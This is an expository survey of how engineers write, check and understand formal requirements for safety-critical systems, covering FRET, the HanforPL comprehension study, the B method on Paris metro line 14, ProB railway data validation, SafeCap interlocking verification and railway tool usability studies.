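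*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) was the first report on an industrial case from outside FRET's development team. The case was a controller for an airliner engine. The industrial partner, an aerospace research centre, supplied 14 English requirements and 20 test cases. After ten months of monthly meetings, the requirements numbered 42: a FRETISH version of each original and 28 more detailed ones.

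Two of the original requirements began "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands". The first translation turned each phrase into a single true-or-false variable, which made it obvious that nobody had defined either one. The test cases showed that a sensor fault meant a reading too far from its normal value, or no reading at all. The meetings showed that "tracking pilot commands" had a precise meaning too, which the English draft had left out. Farrell and colleagues say they had originally misunderstood some of the text.

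The partner's engineers said FRET was useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. But they already knew other formal tools, so their praise is weak evidence that people new to such tools would find it useful.

They also checked the detailed requirements for errors and omissions, but nobody seems to have noticed one problem. Some of the printed requirements join three kinds of sensor fault with "or", then add the conditions about pilot commands with "and", without brackets around the three faults. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the conditions about pilot commands apply only to the last kind of fault. The trouble with brackets in the early TCAS II formulas can therefore also occur within a single field of an English sentence.

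The first 14 translations have no timing field, so FRET defaults to "eventually". The original English required the controller to meet its objectives under sensor faults, which most people would take to mean throughout the fault. The FRETISH version only requires the controller to meet them at some point after the fault begins. The 28 detailed requirements avoid this problem because they all state their timing.

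Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, review this project and three others, and count the timing used in each:

| System | Requirements in FRETISH | Timing omitted or "eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 42 | 14 |
| Mechanical lung ventilator | 121 | 22 |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 13 |
| Robot arm for grasping spent rocket stages | 20 | 17 |

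"Eventually" is sometimes right, as when a robot arm must grasp its target at some point. But when the field is blank, a reviewer sees no word that would prompt them to ask whether "eventually" is right. The "don't care" dots in the AND/OR tables gave reviewers such a prompt.

The review also mentions that the researchers could not express some of the ventilator's 142 requirements in FRETISH. FRETISH has no way to say "for every sensor" either, so they used naming conventions or added this meaning outside FRET. On the robot arm, programs that monitored the running system revealed errors in the requirements themselves, which the team corrected.

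FRET is also used outside aerospace. *From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification* (2023) describes how the physics laboratory CERN integrated it into a tool for checking industrial control programs. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn free English into structured English as a step toward translating it into temporal logic. They warn that language models often translate requirements incorrectly and that people must then spend a lot of effort checking the results.

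### What people think the sentences mean

These projects show that structured English helps teams discuss requirements, but they don't show whether a reader who sees only the finished sentence will understand it. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tests this directly. Their language, HanforPL, contains patterns such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". HanforPL builds on earlier sets of English patterns, and *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time* reports a trial of that general approach in automotive projects at Bosch.

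The participants were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, many of them with contacts in the car industry. The researchers showed them a sentence and a chart of when R and S were true over a few seconds, and asked whether the behaviour satisfied the sentence. The 68 questions covered 17 patterns, with four charts each. A computer program determined the correct answers. Of the 37 people who finished, the researchers excluded one who had misunderstood the task.

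The 26 participants with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the ten with some training answered 79%. The difference was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50%. Results varied greatly from one phrase to another:

| Phrase | Case tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "R holds" | Is R always true? | 94–100% |
| "if R holds, then S …" | S is true while R is false, which is allowed | 61–64% |
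| "after at most 1 second" | Everything happens at once, which is allowed | 47–58% |
| "then S holds afterwards" | S must follow directly, not after a gap | 42–53% |
| "R holds after at most …" | R must then stay true | 53% |
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R is true from the start, which does not count as becoming true | 11–17% |

Scores near 50% suggest that readers were split between two meanings. Scores of 11–17% are far worse than guessing, so most readers must have shared a meaning that the designers had not chosen. They apparently assumed that R had become true just as the chart began. In FRET, a condition that is true at the first step triggers a requirement, which is closer to these readers' assumption. Two structured English languages can therefore treat nearly the same situation in opposite ways, and an engineer who moves between them cannot tell this from the wording.

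HanforPL gave the phrase "holds after at most 2 seconds" two meanings. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" means that R must stay true from then on. After a condition, as in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only needs to be true for a while. The researchers noticed this oversight while preparing the study and left it in to see how people would interpret the phrase. Only 53% chose the official meaning in the first case, but around 90% did in the second.

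Experience in formal logic predicted scores well, with a correlation of 0.65. Experience in requirements engineering had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with scores, and both the best and the worst participants rated their own experience in it highly. This is a problem for structured English, because requirements engineers are among the people it is supposed to spare from learning logic. On the questions about S being true without R, about 70% of the participants with logic training were right, compared with one of the six (17%) with little or none.

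The average of 75% probably understates how well people read ordinary requirements, because Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult cases, and the patterns most common in industry generally scored well. But real requirements have complicated expressions where the study had single letters, and the researchers warn that accuracy could be much lower in practice. The participants also judged only traces that someone else had chosen, and had no diagrams or simulator like FRET's to correct a misreading. Many of the errors have simple fixes, such as adding "immediately" or "persistently" to a pattern, but the designers needed an experiment to find out which words to add.

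### Helping engineers understand verification results

Engineers also have to understand the results of model checking their requirements. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed 41 Bosch engineers, all with some experience of formal methods. Of these, 44% found formal notation at least slightly hard to understand, and 34% found it at least slightly easy. Even among the 11 who called themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. One expert wrote of temporal logic that "you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

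The researchers then asked 13 engineers to find conflicts between the requirements for a system and those for its parts. The first task used an airbag system and the model checker's raw output, with the conflicting requirements highlighted. The second used a power steering system. This time, the engineers saw the conflicting requirements in structured English, and the explanation pointed to the faulty step in the counterexample and gave the value expected there. The number who succeeded rose on every measure:

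| Task | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify both conflicting components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Identify all the conflicting requirements | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Explain the cause | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Propose a correct fix | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

There was no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. However, the second system was harder, which should have lowered the scores. The explanation also named the conflicting components and requirements, so the scores for causes and fixes are better evidence of understanding than the first two rows.

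The study cannot separate the effect of the English translation from that of the other aids. The engineers rated each feature and liked all of them. The researchers single out three features other than the translation as especially helpful: highlighting the conflicting parts of the requirements, naming the component each requirement belongs to, and marking the faulty step in the counterexample.

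## The B method on the driverless Paris metro line 14

With the B method, engineers start from an abstract specification, add detail in steps until it becomes a program, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the old one. In the avionics projects, engineers used formal specifications to check requirements and designs, but did not derive the program from them. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial invented B, and its best-known product is the safety software of Paris metro line 14, which has run without drivers since October 1998.

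The Paris transport operator, RATP, turned to B after testing had missed dangerous errors in SACEM, an earlier system that controlled trains on the RER A suburban line. SACEM contained more than 60,000 lines of code. In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016), who headed an RATP safety division, recalls that tests on site revealed unsafe behaviour after the planned validation had finished. Experts including Abrial then rebuilt the code as a formal model in Z, a notation related to B. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios, according to the slides for the same talk (Bonvoisin, 2017), and engineers corrected these before SACEM entered service in 1989. RATP went on to fund Atelier B, an industrial toolkit for B, and required its supplier, Matra, to use B for line 14, a project known as Météor.

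### From abstract machine to program

A B specification is an abstract machine with variables that record the state, an invariant (a condition that must always hold) and operations that change the state. Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, describes the later version, Event-B, in which each operation is an event with a guard (the condition for the event to happen) and an action (the change it makes). For every event, engineers must prove that if the invariant and the guard hold beforehand, the invariant still holds afterwards. The tools automatically generate the statements to be proved, which are called proof obligations.

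Refinement replaces the abstract machine with a more detailed one. In an invented example, a track section may hold only one train. The abstract machine records which trains are in the section. The refinement has only a true-or-false variable, "clear", which a real controller could store.

| | Abstract machine | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| State | trains, the set of trains in the section | clear, which is true or false |
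| Invariant | trains has at most one member | clear ⇔ (trains = ∅) |
| Start | trains := ∅ | clear := true |
| Train t enters | when trains = ∅, trains := {t} | when clear is true, clear := false |
| The train leaves | when trains ≠ ∅, trains := ∅ | when clear is false, clear := true |

The symbol ∅ means the empty set, and ⇔ means "exactly when". The refinement's invariant links the two levels: "clear" is true exactly when there are no trains in the section. Three of the proof obligations concern a train entering:

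- The abstract invariant survives. After the event, the section contains only t, so it has at most one train.
- The refinement admits a train only when the abstract machine would: (clear ⇔ (trains = ∅)) ∧ clear ⇒ (trains = ∅).
- The link survives. After the event, "clear" is false and "trains = ∅" is false too, so the two still agree.

Suppose an engineer changes the refinement so that "clear" becomes true as soon as the front of the train passes the exit. In the abstract machine, the train leaves only when its last carriage passes the exit. For a few seconds "clear" would be true while the set still contained a train, so the link would fail and nobody could prove the obligation.

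However, the mathematics does not define what "leaves" means. If whoever wrote the abstract machine also took it to mean that the front of the train had passed the exit, every proof would succeed, but the controller could let a second train into the section while the first train's last carriages were still there. To catch this error, someone has to ask what the event stands for on a real track.

Refinement continues until the model uses only the kinds of data and instructions that a computer can execute, and a translator then produces code. When the prover cannot discharge an obligation, the cause may be a mistake, but *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) lists two other possibilities: the prover may fail to find a proof that exists, or it may lack a mathematical rule that the proof needs. Engineers have to work out which cause applies, and they can often spot a real mistake by reading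 the obligation.

### What the Météor team proved

Patrick Behm and colleagues described the project in a 1999 paper, and Abrial later compared it with a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, near Paris:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada code generated | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
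| Human effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

By these figures, the prover handled about 92% of line 14's proof obligations automatically, and engineers guided it through the other 2,250 or so. *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel 2021) gives the automatic share as 83%. The B code covered only the safety-critical third of the software, which handled tasks such as running and stopping the trains and opening the doors. Engineers did no unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) on that part, and it passed all its overall tests.

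Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in service. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016, after 18 years of operation, that the software had never needed modification. These sources are not neutral, since Abrial invented B, Lecomte works for ClearSy (the company behind Atelier B), and RATP had paid for the toolkit. But RATP also ran the trains, and a fault in a driverless metro that carried 350,000 passengers a day would have been hard to overlook.

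RATP's later experience suggests that ordinary testing would have missed errors. From 2010 it applied formal proof to finished software from suppliers, some of whom had not used the B method. Bonvoisin says this always revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed.

### What people still had to read

In principle, the proofs establish that the generated program agrees with the top-level machine, so nobody has to read the thousands of lines in between to check. People still have to compare the top-level machine with the informal requirements. No proof obligation covers that comparison, because the requirements are written in ordinary language.

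Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical model for automatic train protection, the software that triggers the emergency brake when a train goes too fast. One top-level function runs in every cycle. Its specification gives the conditions the new values must satisfy, but not the calculation that produces them. The engineers deliberately keep the specification different from the implementation, because otherwise they would only be proving that a copy matched the original. A reviewer can also check the specification against the requirements, and it is simpler than the algorithm. The whole model is still large, with 50,000 lines of machines and 45,000 lines of implementations.

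Some of the proofs need human review too. For this model, the engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and a mistaken rule could let it "prove" something false. A second prover confirmed 85% of the rules. An engineer had to write a proof in ordinary language for each of the other 450 or so, and a third party then checked it.

Neither Abrial nor Lecomte and colleagues say who compared Météor's top-level machine with its requirements. Lecomte and colleagues do say that a typical B team consists of software engineers who are comfortable with abstraction and a local expert, often with a PhD, who settles technical questions. The engineers take introductory courses in the language and in running B projects, then get close support for the first few months. The TCAS II reviewers received only a ten-minute tutorial. The TCAS II group changed its notation until outsiders could read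 it, whereas B keeps the notation of logic and set theory and uses proof to reduce how much people must read. One objection ClearSy has heard from other industries is "we are not able to understand your deliverable".

### Errors in the requirements

*The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021) describes a train controller whose new software was fully proved but could not stop the train precisely at the station. Engineers had reconstructed the requirements from an older system of hard-wired logic, and the resulting specification did not describe a controller capable of stopping the train precisely. Lecomte therefore says that proved software is no guarantee in itself, and credits Météor's success to the effort that went into the system as a whole.

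Abrial also emphasises requirements. Météor's team had a requirements document written for the project, while the Roissy team adapted one from a shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport. The adapted document caused several problems that engineers found only while building the B model, by trying to state the requirements exactly. Leveson's group similarly found errors in its draft of TCAS II while changing notation.

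Even this can fail to catch a missing requirement if everyone considers it too obvious to write down. Abrial once read a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system that left out the requirement to avoid false alarms. The people who wrote it told him that "of course everybody knows" this. He recommends splitting such documents into short, numbered requirements and a separate explanatory text. New readers need the explanations, but later they need to find the requirements quickly and trace each one into the design.

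A proof can also mislead when its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Leuschel describes a fully proven model of a parsing algorithm in which one symbol was wrong. The model used ">->>", which requires a one-to-one matching that uses every element of the target set, instead of ">->", which allows some to go unused. This made the assumptions contradictory, so the proofs established nothing about a real parser. Nobody noticed until a tool for running the model could not find values that satisfied the assumptions.

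### Event-B and models of whole systems

Abrial and others developed Event-B from the mid-1990s to model a whole system, including its equipment and operating procedures, before anyone specifies the software. They wanted to justify the software specification itself. *The History and Evolution of B and Event-B*, by Körner, Krings and colleagues, lists this system modelling as one of three industrial uses of B, alongside developing software and checking data. Its authors include Michael Butler, Lecomte and Leuschel, who have all worked on B or its tools.

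Lecomte and colleagues describe several attempts that failed. In one project, for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, they refined specifications into circuit designs. The circuits passed their tests, but engineers had to describe the same system dozens of times at different levels of detail. One model went through 190 iterations, and the work occupied ClearSy's best people. The method was not widely adopted. In other projects they gave up refinement and wrote one detailed model, with a dictionary explaining its variables and events in ordinary language. They used these models mainly to find ambiguities in existing documents, and eventually abandoned that approach too.

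A third approach did better. From 2010 to 2012, ClearSy analysed a new train control system for line 7 of the New York subway. Its engineers set out to capture the reasoning for why trains could not collide, derail or go too fast, including the parts that depended on people following procedures. They split this reasoning into separate models of one or two pages each. Lecomte and colleagues say a non-expert can understand each model, and that ordinary engineers can now do work that used to need their best specialists, but they do not report testing the models on non-experts. Someone who understands every model may still miss an assumption that none of them contains. But two pages are much easier to review than hundreds of events spread over tens of refinement levels, and ClearSy halved the effort on a later project by reusing the New York models.

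### Running the model instead of reading it

Animation can also help readers: a tool runs the model and shows its state after each event. Leuschel's group at the University of Düsseldorf develops ProB, an animator and model checker for B models. As text, a state of a railway model is a long list that marks each named stretch of track as "free", "occupied" or "unknown". ProB can draw the same state as a track diagram with trains on it. Leuschel says this makes a model understandable even to domain experts who cannot read the notation.

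He also uses animation to find errors he would not have thought to write properties for. Christophe Metayer, of the company Systerel, told him that every model nobody had animated contained errors, even if someone had proved it. That is one engineer's impression, but the parsing model is consistent with it.

The largest test involved Hybrid Level 3, a European train control concept. Trackside equipment can normally detect only that a section is occupied. Hybrid Level 3 divides the section into virtual parts, so a second train can follow the first into the same section. A team from Düsseldorf and the supplier Thales wrote a B model of the concept and found more than 50 issues in successive versions of its specification. There was no time to program a separate prototype for a field demonstration, so in December 2017 they ran the model itself in real time with real trains in England. Afterwards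 they could replay the log step by step to investigate problems.

Leuschel does not say how many of the 50 issues came from watching animations and how many from writing or checking the model. An animation also shows only one trace at a time. A signalling engineer can recognise a dangerous situation on the diagram without learning B, but only if somebody brings the model to that state. Leuschel therefore recommends using animation together with proof and model checking.

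### Checking the track data

Suppliers reuse the same proven software on many lines and supply the details of each line as data. The proof depends on assumptions about that data. *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, by Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues, gives the example of a stopping-distance calculation that is correct only if the track's slope stays between −5% and +5%. The proof no longer applies if the data contains a slope of 6%. Data that wrongly records a 6% slope as 4% satisfies the assumption, but the train may still not stop in time.

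Railway engineers call this work data validation, although checking data against fixed rules is verification in the sense used here. People used to do it by hand, and *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) reports that checking 100,000 items usually took them more than six months.

Siemens, which had taken over Matra's metro business, first tried to automate the work with Atelier B. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the results for the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. Atelier B could not handle about 80 of some 300 assumptions, and checking those by hand took about a person-month. Siemens then gave the models to the Düsseldorf group without mentioning that they contained errors. ProB reported four false formulas. The group first suspected a bug in ProB, but these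 were exactly the errors Siemens had found by hand. ProB's check took about 17 minutes, and less than one minute with later versions of the software on a newer laptop.

Siemens then used ProB on lines it was building or extending. These results come from Falampin and colleagues:

| Project | Assertions checked | False |
|---|---|---|
| Algiers line 1 | 2,348 | 22 |
| São Paulo line 4 | 4,395 | 19 |
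| Paris line 1, control of track sections | 9,018 | 28 |
| Paris line 1, supervision of the whole line | 2,024 | 12 |
| Extension of the Roissy shuttle | 3,033 | 0 |

A property is counted in the totals once for each part of a line, so 22 false assertions may come from fewer than 22 mistakes. A false assertion is also not always dangerous. In São Paulo, some properties had crashed Atelier B's prover, so engineers had commented them out. ProB checked these properties and found that the data violated some of them. The engineers concluded that the problem was not critical, but the old process had missed it.

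Few people could have found these errors by reading the formulas. One property from Algiers fills about 20 lines with nested brackets and abbreviated French names. ProB displays a false formula as a tree that shows the value of each part, with true parts in green and false parts in red. In San Juan, one formula required two sets to be equal, and the tool showed that the number 19 was in one but not the other. An engineer can look up item 19 without working through the formula. Alstom's tool, which Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel describe, splits each rule into small steps and gives each step an error message in ordinary language, with the faulty values filled in. At Siemens, B experts used to take part in every data check, but now they are needed only when something fails.

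Even experts could misread simple expressions. Suppose sm(x,y) stands for x + y. Most people would expect 2 × sm(1,4) to equal 10, but Atelier B substitutes the text without brackets and gets 2 × 1 + 4, which is 6. The developers of ProB considered this a trap and made their tool return 10. The same line of a formal specification therefore had two exact meanings, depending on the tool. Such disagreements are one reason to test the tools. Bendisposto (2014), in *Who watches the watchers*, explains that this testing became mandatory as companies came to rely on ProB for safety-critical data.

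### Who checks the rules

When checking is automated, people read the rules instead of the data. Lecomte and colleagues say that most rules fit on one page, though some run to ten. Their writers need to understand both mathematical logic and railway signalling. Independent engineers then read each rule and test it on faulty data to show that it catches every class of error it should. This also tests how well the engineers understand the rule, because they have to work out what data should violate it.

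ClearSy now also has a language model write rules. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a project in which Anthropic's Claude drafted 82 rules for European train control data. One concerns balises, the transponders between the rails that send information to passing trains. Two balises in the same group, on the same stretch of track, must be at least five metres apart:

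for all balises a and b in the same group on the same stretch, if position(a) < position(b), then position(b) − position(a) ≥ 5 m

This is easy to read, but the solver multiplies distances by 100, so the rule has to use 500 for five metres. A rule that used 5 would accept balises five centimetres apart. Early drafts of the distance rules contained mistakes of this kind.

The team ran 42 of the rules on data with deliberate errors. Seven rules failed, each matching a planted error, and 28 passed. The other seven had nothing to check because the data contained no items they applied to. The solver reports these separately. Otherwise, a reader could mistake an untested rule for one that had passed, because in ordinary logic a rule about every loop in the track is true of a track with no loops.

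Lecomte and Germain assign each kind of document to particular reviewers. A signalling engineer and a specialist in B's notation together check that the rules cover the official requirements and interpret them correctly. The notation specialist checks each drafted rule against the clause it came from. When the solver reports an error, both decide whether the data or the rule is at fault before anyone acts on it. Reviewers and tools have caught plausible but wrong drafts, including some that confused a position along one stretch of track with a position on the whole line. The review is still under way, and the team has not yet published how many drafts its reviewers rejected.

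## Railway interlocking rules and the engineers who check them

An interlocking is the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements at a station or junction. It controls the signals and the points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another), and it lets a signal turn green only when the track beyond is safe. A computer-based interlocking combines general software with data for one place. This data determines how the interlocking responds to each signaller's request and each train movement, so it amounts to a program, unlike data such as slopes or balise positions.

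### Two routes through a junction

A route runs from one signal to the next. Signalling engineers list what each route needs in a control table. Suppose that a branch line joins a main line at points P. Signal 1 protects the junction on the main line and signal 2 protects it on the branch. Both routes end at signal 3. Track section A contains the points, and section B covers the rest of the track up to signal 3. A simplified control table for this invented junction is:

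| Route | Position of points P | Sections that must be clear | Route that must not be set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Normal | A, B | 2 to 3 |
| 2 to 3 | Reverse | A, B | 1 to 3 |

"Normal" and "reverse" are the two positions of the points. In linear temporal logic, the first row becomes:

G(green1 ⇒ (normal ∧ clearA ∧ clearB ∧ ¬set23))

The row and the formula contain the same conditions, but the row leaves out when they apply. A signalling engineer would probably take them as conditions for turning signal 1 green, but the formula requires them for as long as the signal stays green. A train passing signal 1 enters section A a moment before the signal turns red. If the model includes that delay, a model checker will report an ordinary train movement as a violation.

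The formula also permits a derailment. Once signal 1 is red, the formula places no condition on the points, so they could move while the train is still on top of them. Preventing this takes a separate rule, in which "moveP" means that the interlocking orders the points to move:

G(moveP ⇒ clearA)

Someone who only compared the first formula with its row would find no mistake, because both omit this rule. A signalling engineer would know to look for it.

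### General rules and site data

A large station has far more than two routes, and writing separate formulas for each would be slow and repetitive. Engineers can instead write a rule once for every layout. *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes this approach for interlockings. The safety condition refers to routes and signals in general, a description of the site makes it specific, and a model of the actual interlocking completes the problem for the computer to check. A general rule that covers the junction might be:

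for every route r, if the signal at the start of r is green, then all the points on r are in the position r needs and all the sections of r are clear

Filling in the details of route 1 to 3 gives the first formula without its last condition. Signals 1 and 2 still cannot both be green, because the points cannot be normal and reverse at once.

Reviewers have to read this rule only once, however many stations it covers, but a mistake in it would affect them all. The data for each site can contain other errors. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) reports that Belgian engineers prepared this data by hand. If they forgot one of the conditions for a green signal, a colleague could easily find the omission by reading the data or running a simulator. Other errors were much harder to find, and nobody could test every scenario.

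### Checking British interlockings with SafeCap

In *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021), Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues describe SafeCap, a tool they built to check the most common type of computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines. SafeCap checks interlockings against 55 signalling principles, which railway experts developed to keep risk acceptably low and the industry publishes as standards. It does not try to prove directly that trains never collide. The developers call that "almost hopeless", because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, and some trains have to share a platform or couple together. A successful proof therefore shows that an interlocking follows the accepted rules. The argument that the rules are good enough rests on expert review and long experience of running trains.

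Before the team writes a principle in logic, it agrees on a version in semi-formal English. The principle about moving points requires that whenever the interlocking orders points to a new position, all the track sections over them are clear. Signalling engineers can review that sentence, but someone still has to translate it correctly into logic. In *Automating consistency verification of safety requirements for railway interlocking systems*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues automate the translation with a structured language called SafeNL. Their software also checks that the requirements are consistent.

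SafeCap converts an interlocking's program into a list of possible state changes, typically about 10,000. It treats each principle like an invariant in B and tries to prove that no change can break it. With about 50 principles, this gives half a million statements to prove. Checking every reachable state instead would be infeasible, because the system may have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them.

The team gives figures for three recent projects, each covering a substantial area such as a large station:

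| Project | Routes | Points | Signals | State changes | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 83 | 11,078 | 37 seconds |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 92 | 4,462 | 3 seconds |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 84 | 112,560 | 265 seconds |

In two years, the team checked 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 for live signalling projects. In the trials, SafeCap consistently found known errors, including some that people had planted. It took minutes, while manual checking or testing would have taken weeks.

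The violations that SafeCap reported were of four kinds:

- Errors that engineers needed to correct.
- Vulnerabilities, where something else in the program currently makes the dangerous situation impossible, but a later change could make it possible.
- Intentional exceptions, such as letting a train approach another one to couple to it.
- False alarms.

Vulnerabilities are common enough to need their own category partly because computers used to be slow, so interlocking programs save processing time by skipping checks whose results follow from other checks. For example, the interlocking locks all the parts of a route together and releases them in order as the train moves. If several sets of points on the route always move together, the program may test only whether the last part is free, since the earlier parts must then be free too. An engineer who later changes apparently unrelated data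 could invalidate this reasoning without noticing.

SafeCap cannot distinguish an intentional exception from a mistake, because the program it checks does not record the reasons behind its code. A signalling expert therefore interprets the results, sorts the violations into categories and chooses which counterexamples to include in the report. The report shows each violation beside the relevant code and part of the track plan, so readers never see the formal logic. A specialist in formal methods adjusts the proof strategies when necessary.

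These two experts also sometimes adjust the principles for a particular project, even after the first review. Some changes prevent false alarms by excluding cases that another principle already forbids. Such an exclusion is safe only if SafeCap also checks the other principle, so reviewers have to consider the principles together.

Iliasov and colleagues report that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the provable statements caused a false alarm because the prover failed to prove them. Project X had about 609,000 statements, so this rate would allow up to about 60 false alarms. The rate appears to leave out false alarms from principles that do not fit the way engineers wrote a program. The share of reported violations that were false would be more useful to an engineer working through the results, but the team gives neither that share nor the number of violations at each station.

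British signalling companies used SafeCap in addition to manual checks and tests. The SafeCap team was preparing a safety case for replacing some of these, and treated undetected errors as the most serious risk. The proofs depend on conditions outside the program. When the plan shows two sets of points moving together, for example, the proofs hold only if the installers wired them that way.

### Ambiguities in the Hybrid Level 3 document

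Engineers have had a long time to settle the signalling principles for ordinary interlockings. Hybrid Level 3, the train control concept that the Düsseldorf team ran with real trains, was new, and engineers had described it in an English document. *The Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Case Study* set the July 2017 version of that document as a problem for a conference on formal methods. Several groups then modelled the same text, so it was read unusually thoroughly.

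The document gives each virtual section of track one of four states. A "free" section is empty, and an "occupied" one contains only a train that is in radio contact. An "ambiguous" section contains such a train and possibly something else. An "unknown" section has no train in contact but may not be empty. Numbered rules, with conditions written in English, determine when a section changes state.

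Arcaini, Ježek and Kofroň (2018), in *Modelling the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Case Study in Spin*, translated the rules for a model checker called SPIN. Before each update, their model counted how many rules applied. In one of the document's own worked examples, a train had just left an ambiguous section, and two rules applied at once:

| Rule | Condition | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 9A | The trackside detector shows that the whole stretch of track is free | Free |
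| 10A | "All reporting trains" have left the virtual section | Unknown |

Each rule makes sense alone, but together they conflict, because the section cannot be both free and unknown. The team could not tell whether "all reporting trains" meant the trains on that stretch of track or every train in the system. They also doubted that rule 10A should apply, because it referred to paragraphs about trains that might have lost some of their carriages, and the trains in the example were complete.

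The model checker also found a collision, in about 30 seconds. A train stopped reporting its position but kept moving through several virtual sections. A timer should have expired and alerted the system, but in this trace it did not, and the following train entered the section the first one occupied. The model let timers run for any length of time, so the trace may be unrealistic. But the document gave no exact relationship between the timers, train speed and section length that would rule it out. It suggested only that 5 to 10 seconds "would seem to be practical" for one value. A railway engineer might accept that as sensible advice, but it is not enough to prove that the trains stay apart.

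Arcaini and colleagues needed two weeks to write the model and two more to debug it. The model never contained more than two trains, and they did not explore all of its states, so they may have missed other problems. Other groups working on the same document also had trouble with its state rules and timers.

The document was also unclear about trains that lose carriages. It calls a complete train "integer", but the Düsseldorf team found that it uses the word in different senses. It also does not fully explain how to derive the status the rules need from a train's reports, so the team had to choose an interpretation. *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) compares two models whose authors worked separately. One author assumed that every train with the European control equipment could confirm that it was complete and therefore report the position of its rear. The other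 allowed for trains that could report only their front. The first author may have been simplifying on purpose, but a proof about that model would not cover every train in the second.

The modellers needed help from people who knew how the railway should work to decide which reading of the document was right. *Validation Obligations* (2021) reports that drawings of the model's states were "extremely useful" in helping domain experts understand and correct the issues, and that the modelling led to revised versions of the document.

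### What railway engineers think of formal tools

Alessio Ferrari, Maurice ter Beek, Franco Mazzanti and colleagues at Italy's National Research Council studied opinions of formal tools as part of ASTRail, a European project on new signalling technology. *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain* (Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 44 people at a conference on formal methods for railways, half of them academics and half practitioners. Interlockings were the most common application, and 61% of respondents had worked on them.

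Respondents could choose up to five of sixteen desirable qualities in a tool. The most common choice was maturity (75%), followed by ease of learning for a railway software developer (45.5%) and good documentation (43.2%). Only 13.6% chose low cost. People who attend such a conference probably like formal methods more than most railway engineers do. The option about learning also referred to software developers, who may find formal notation easier than signalling engineers do.

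*Comparing Formal Tools for System Design* (Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues, 2020) asked experts to compare nine tools. Three of the researchers modelled the same system, which keeps trains apart by calculating a safe zone around each moving train. They had about ten days for each model. Two more researchers organised their observations, and 12 outside specialists commented on the tools they knew.

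No tool suited every task, and the experts disagreed about how hard some were to use. The researchers listed the need for a background in theorem proving as a drawback of Atelier B, but one of the specialists replied that any engineer could learn to complete most of its proofs with a day or two of training. The researchers also thought that specifications for the model checkers SPIN and NuSMV were not a user-friendly way to share a design with everyone involved. They advised railway companies to hire formal methods consultants and, if possible, seat them with the railway engineers.

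The third study asked railway engineers directly. Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design*, showed seven tools to nine practitioners from one railway supplier. Almost all of them had more than ten years' experience in the industry, and none had used formal methods. They watched a 15-minute demonstration of each tool on a system they already knew, then filled in a standard usability questionnaire. On its scale from 0 to 100, about 52 counts as "OK" and 73 as "good":

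| Tool | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulink | 76.4 |
| ProB | 62.2 |
| UPPAAL | 61.7 |
| UMC | 57.2 |
| SPIN | 56.9 |
| Atelier B | 45.6 |
| nuXmv | 36.7 |

Simulink, the most popular tool, uses diagrams and has a polished interface. SPIN has only a limited graphical interface but still scored higher than Atelier B. In discussion, the participants said SPIN's language looked familiar because it resembles C, a common programming language. How readable these engineers found a tool's language therefore depended partly on what they had read before.

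The researchers concluded that usability may not be a strong barrier to adopting formal tools. However, the participants had not used the tools, and the questionnaire asked them to imagine how confident they would feel. The researchers reasonably argue that engineers need to understand models and results but don't need to be able to operate the tools, yet the study did not test whether participants had this understanding or could find a mistake in a model. In a separate comparison of 13 tools, the researchers left out the readability of the notation because judging it would require experiments.

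Few such experiments exist for railways. *Models for formal methods and tools* (ter Beek, 2025) summarises a review of 328 papers on formal methods in railways from 1989 to 2020. Many of the papers contained only examples or experience reports, and just 79 had a co-author from industry. Ter Beek writes that railway engineers typically lack the knowledge to turn their usual models into formal ones, and calls for controlled experiments on how easily people learn formal methods.

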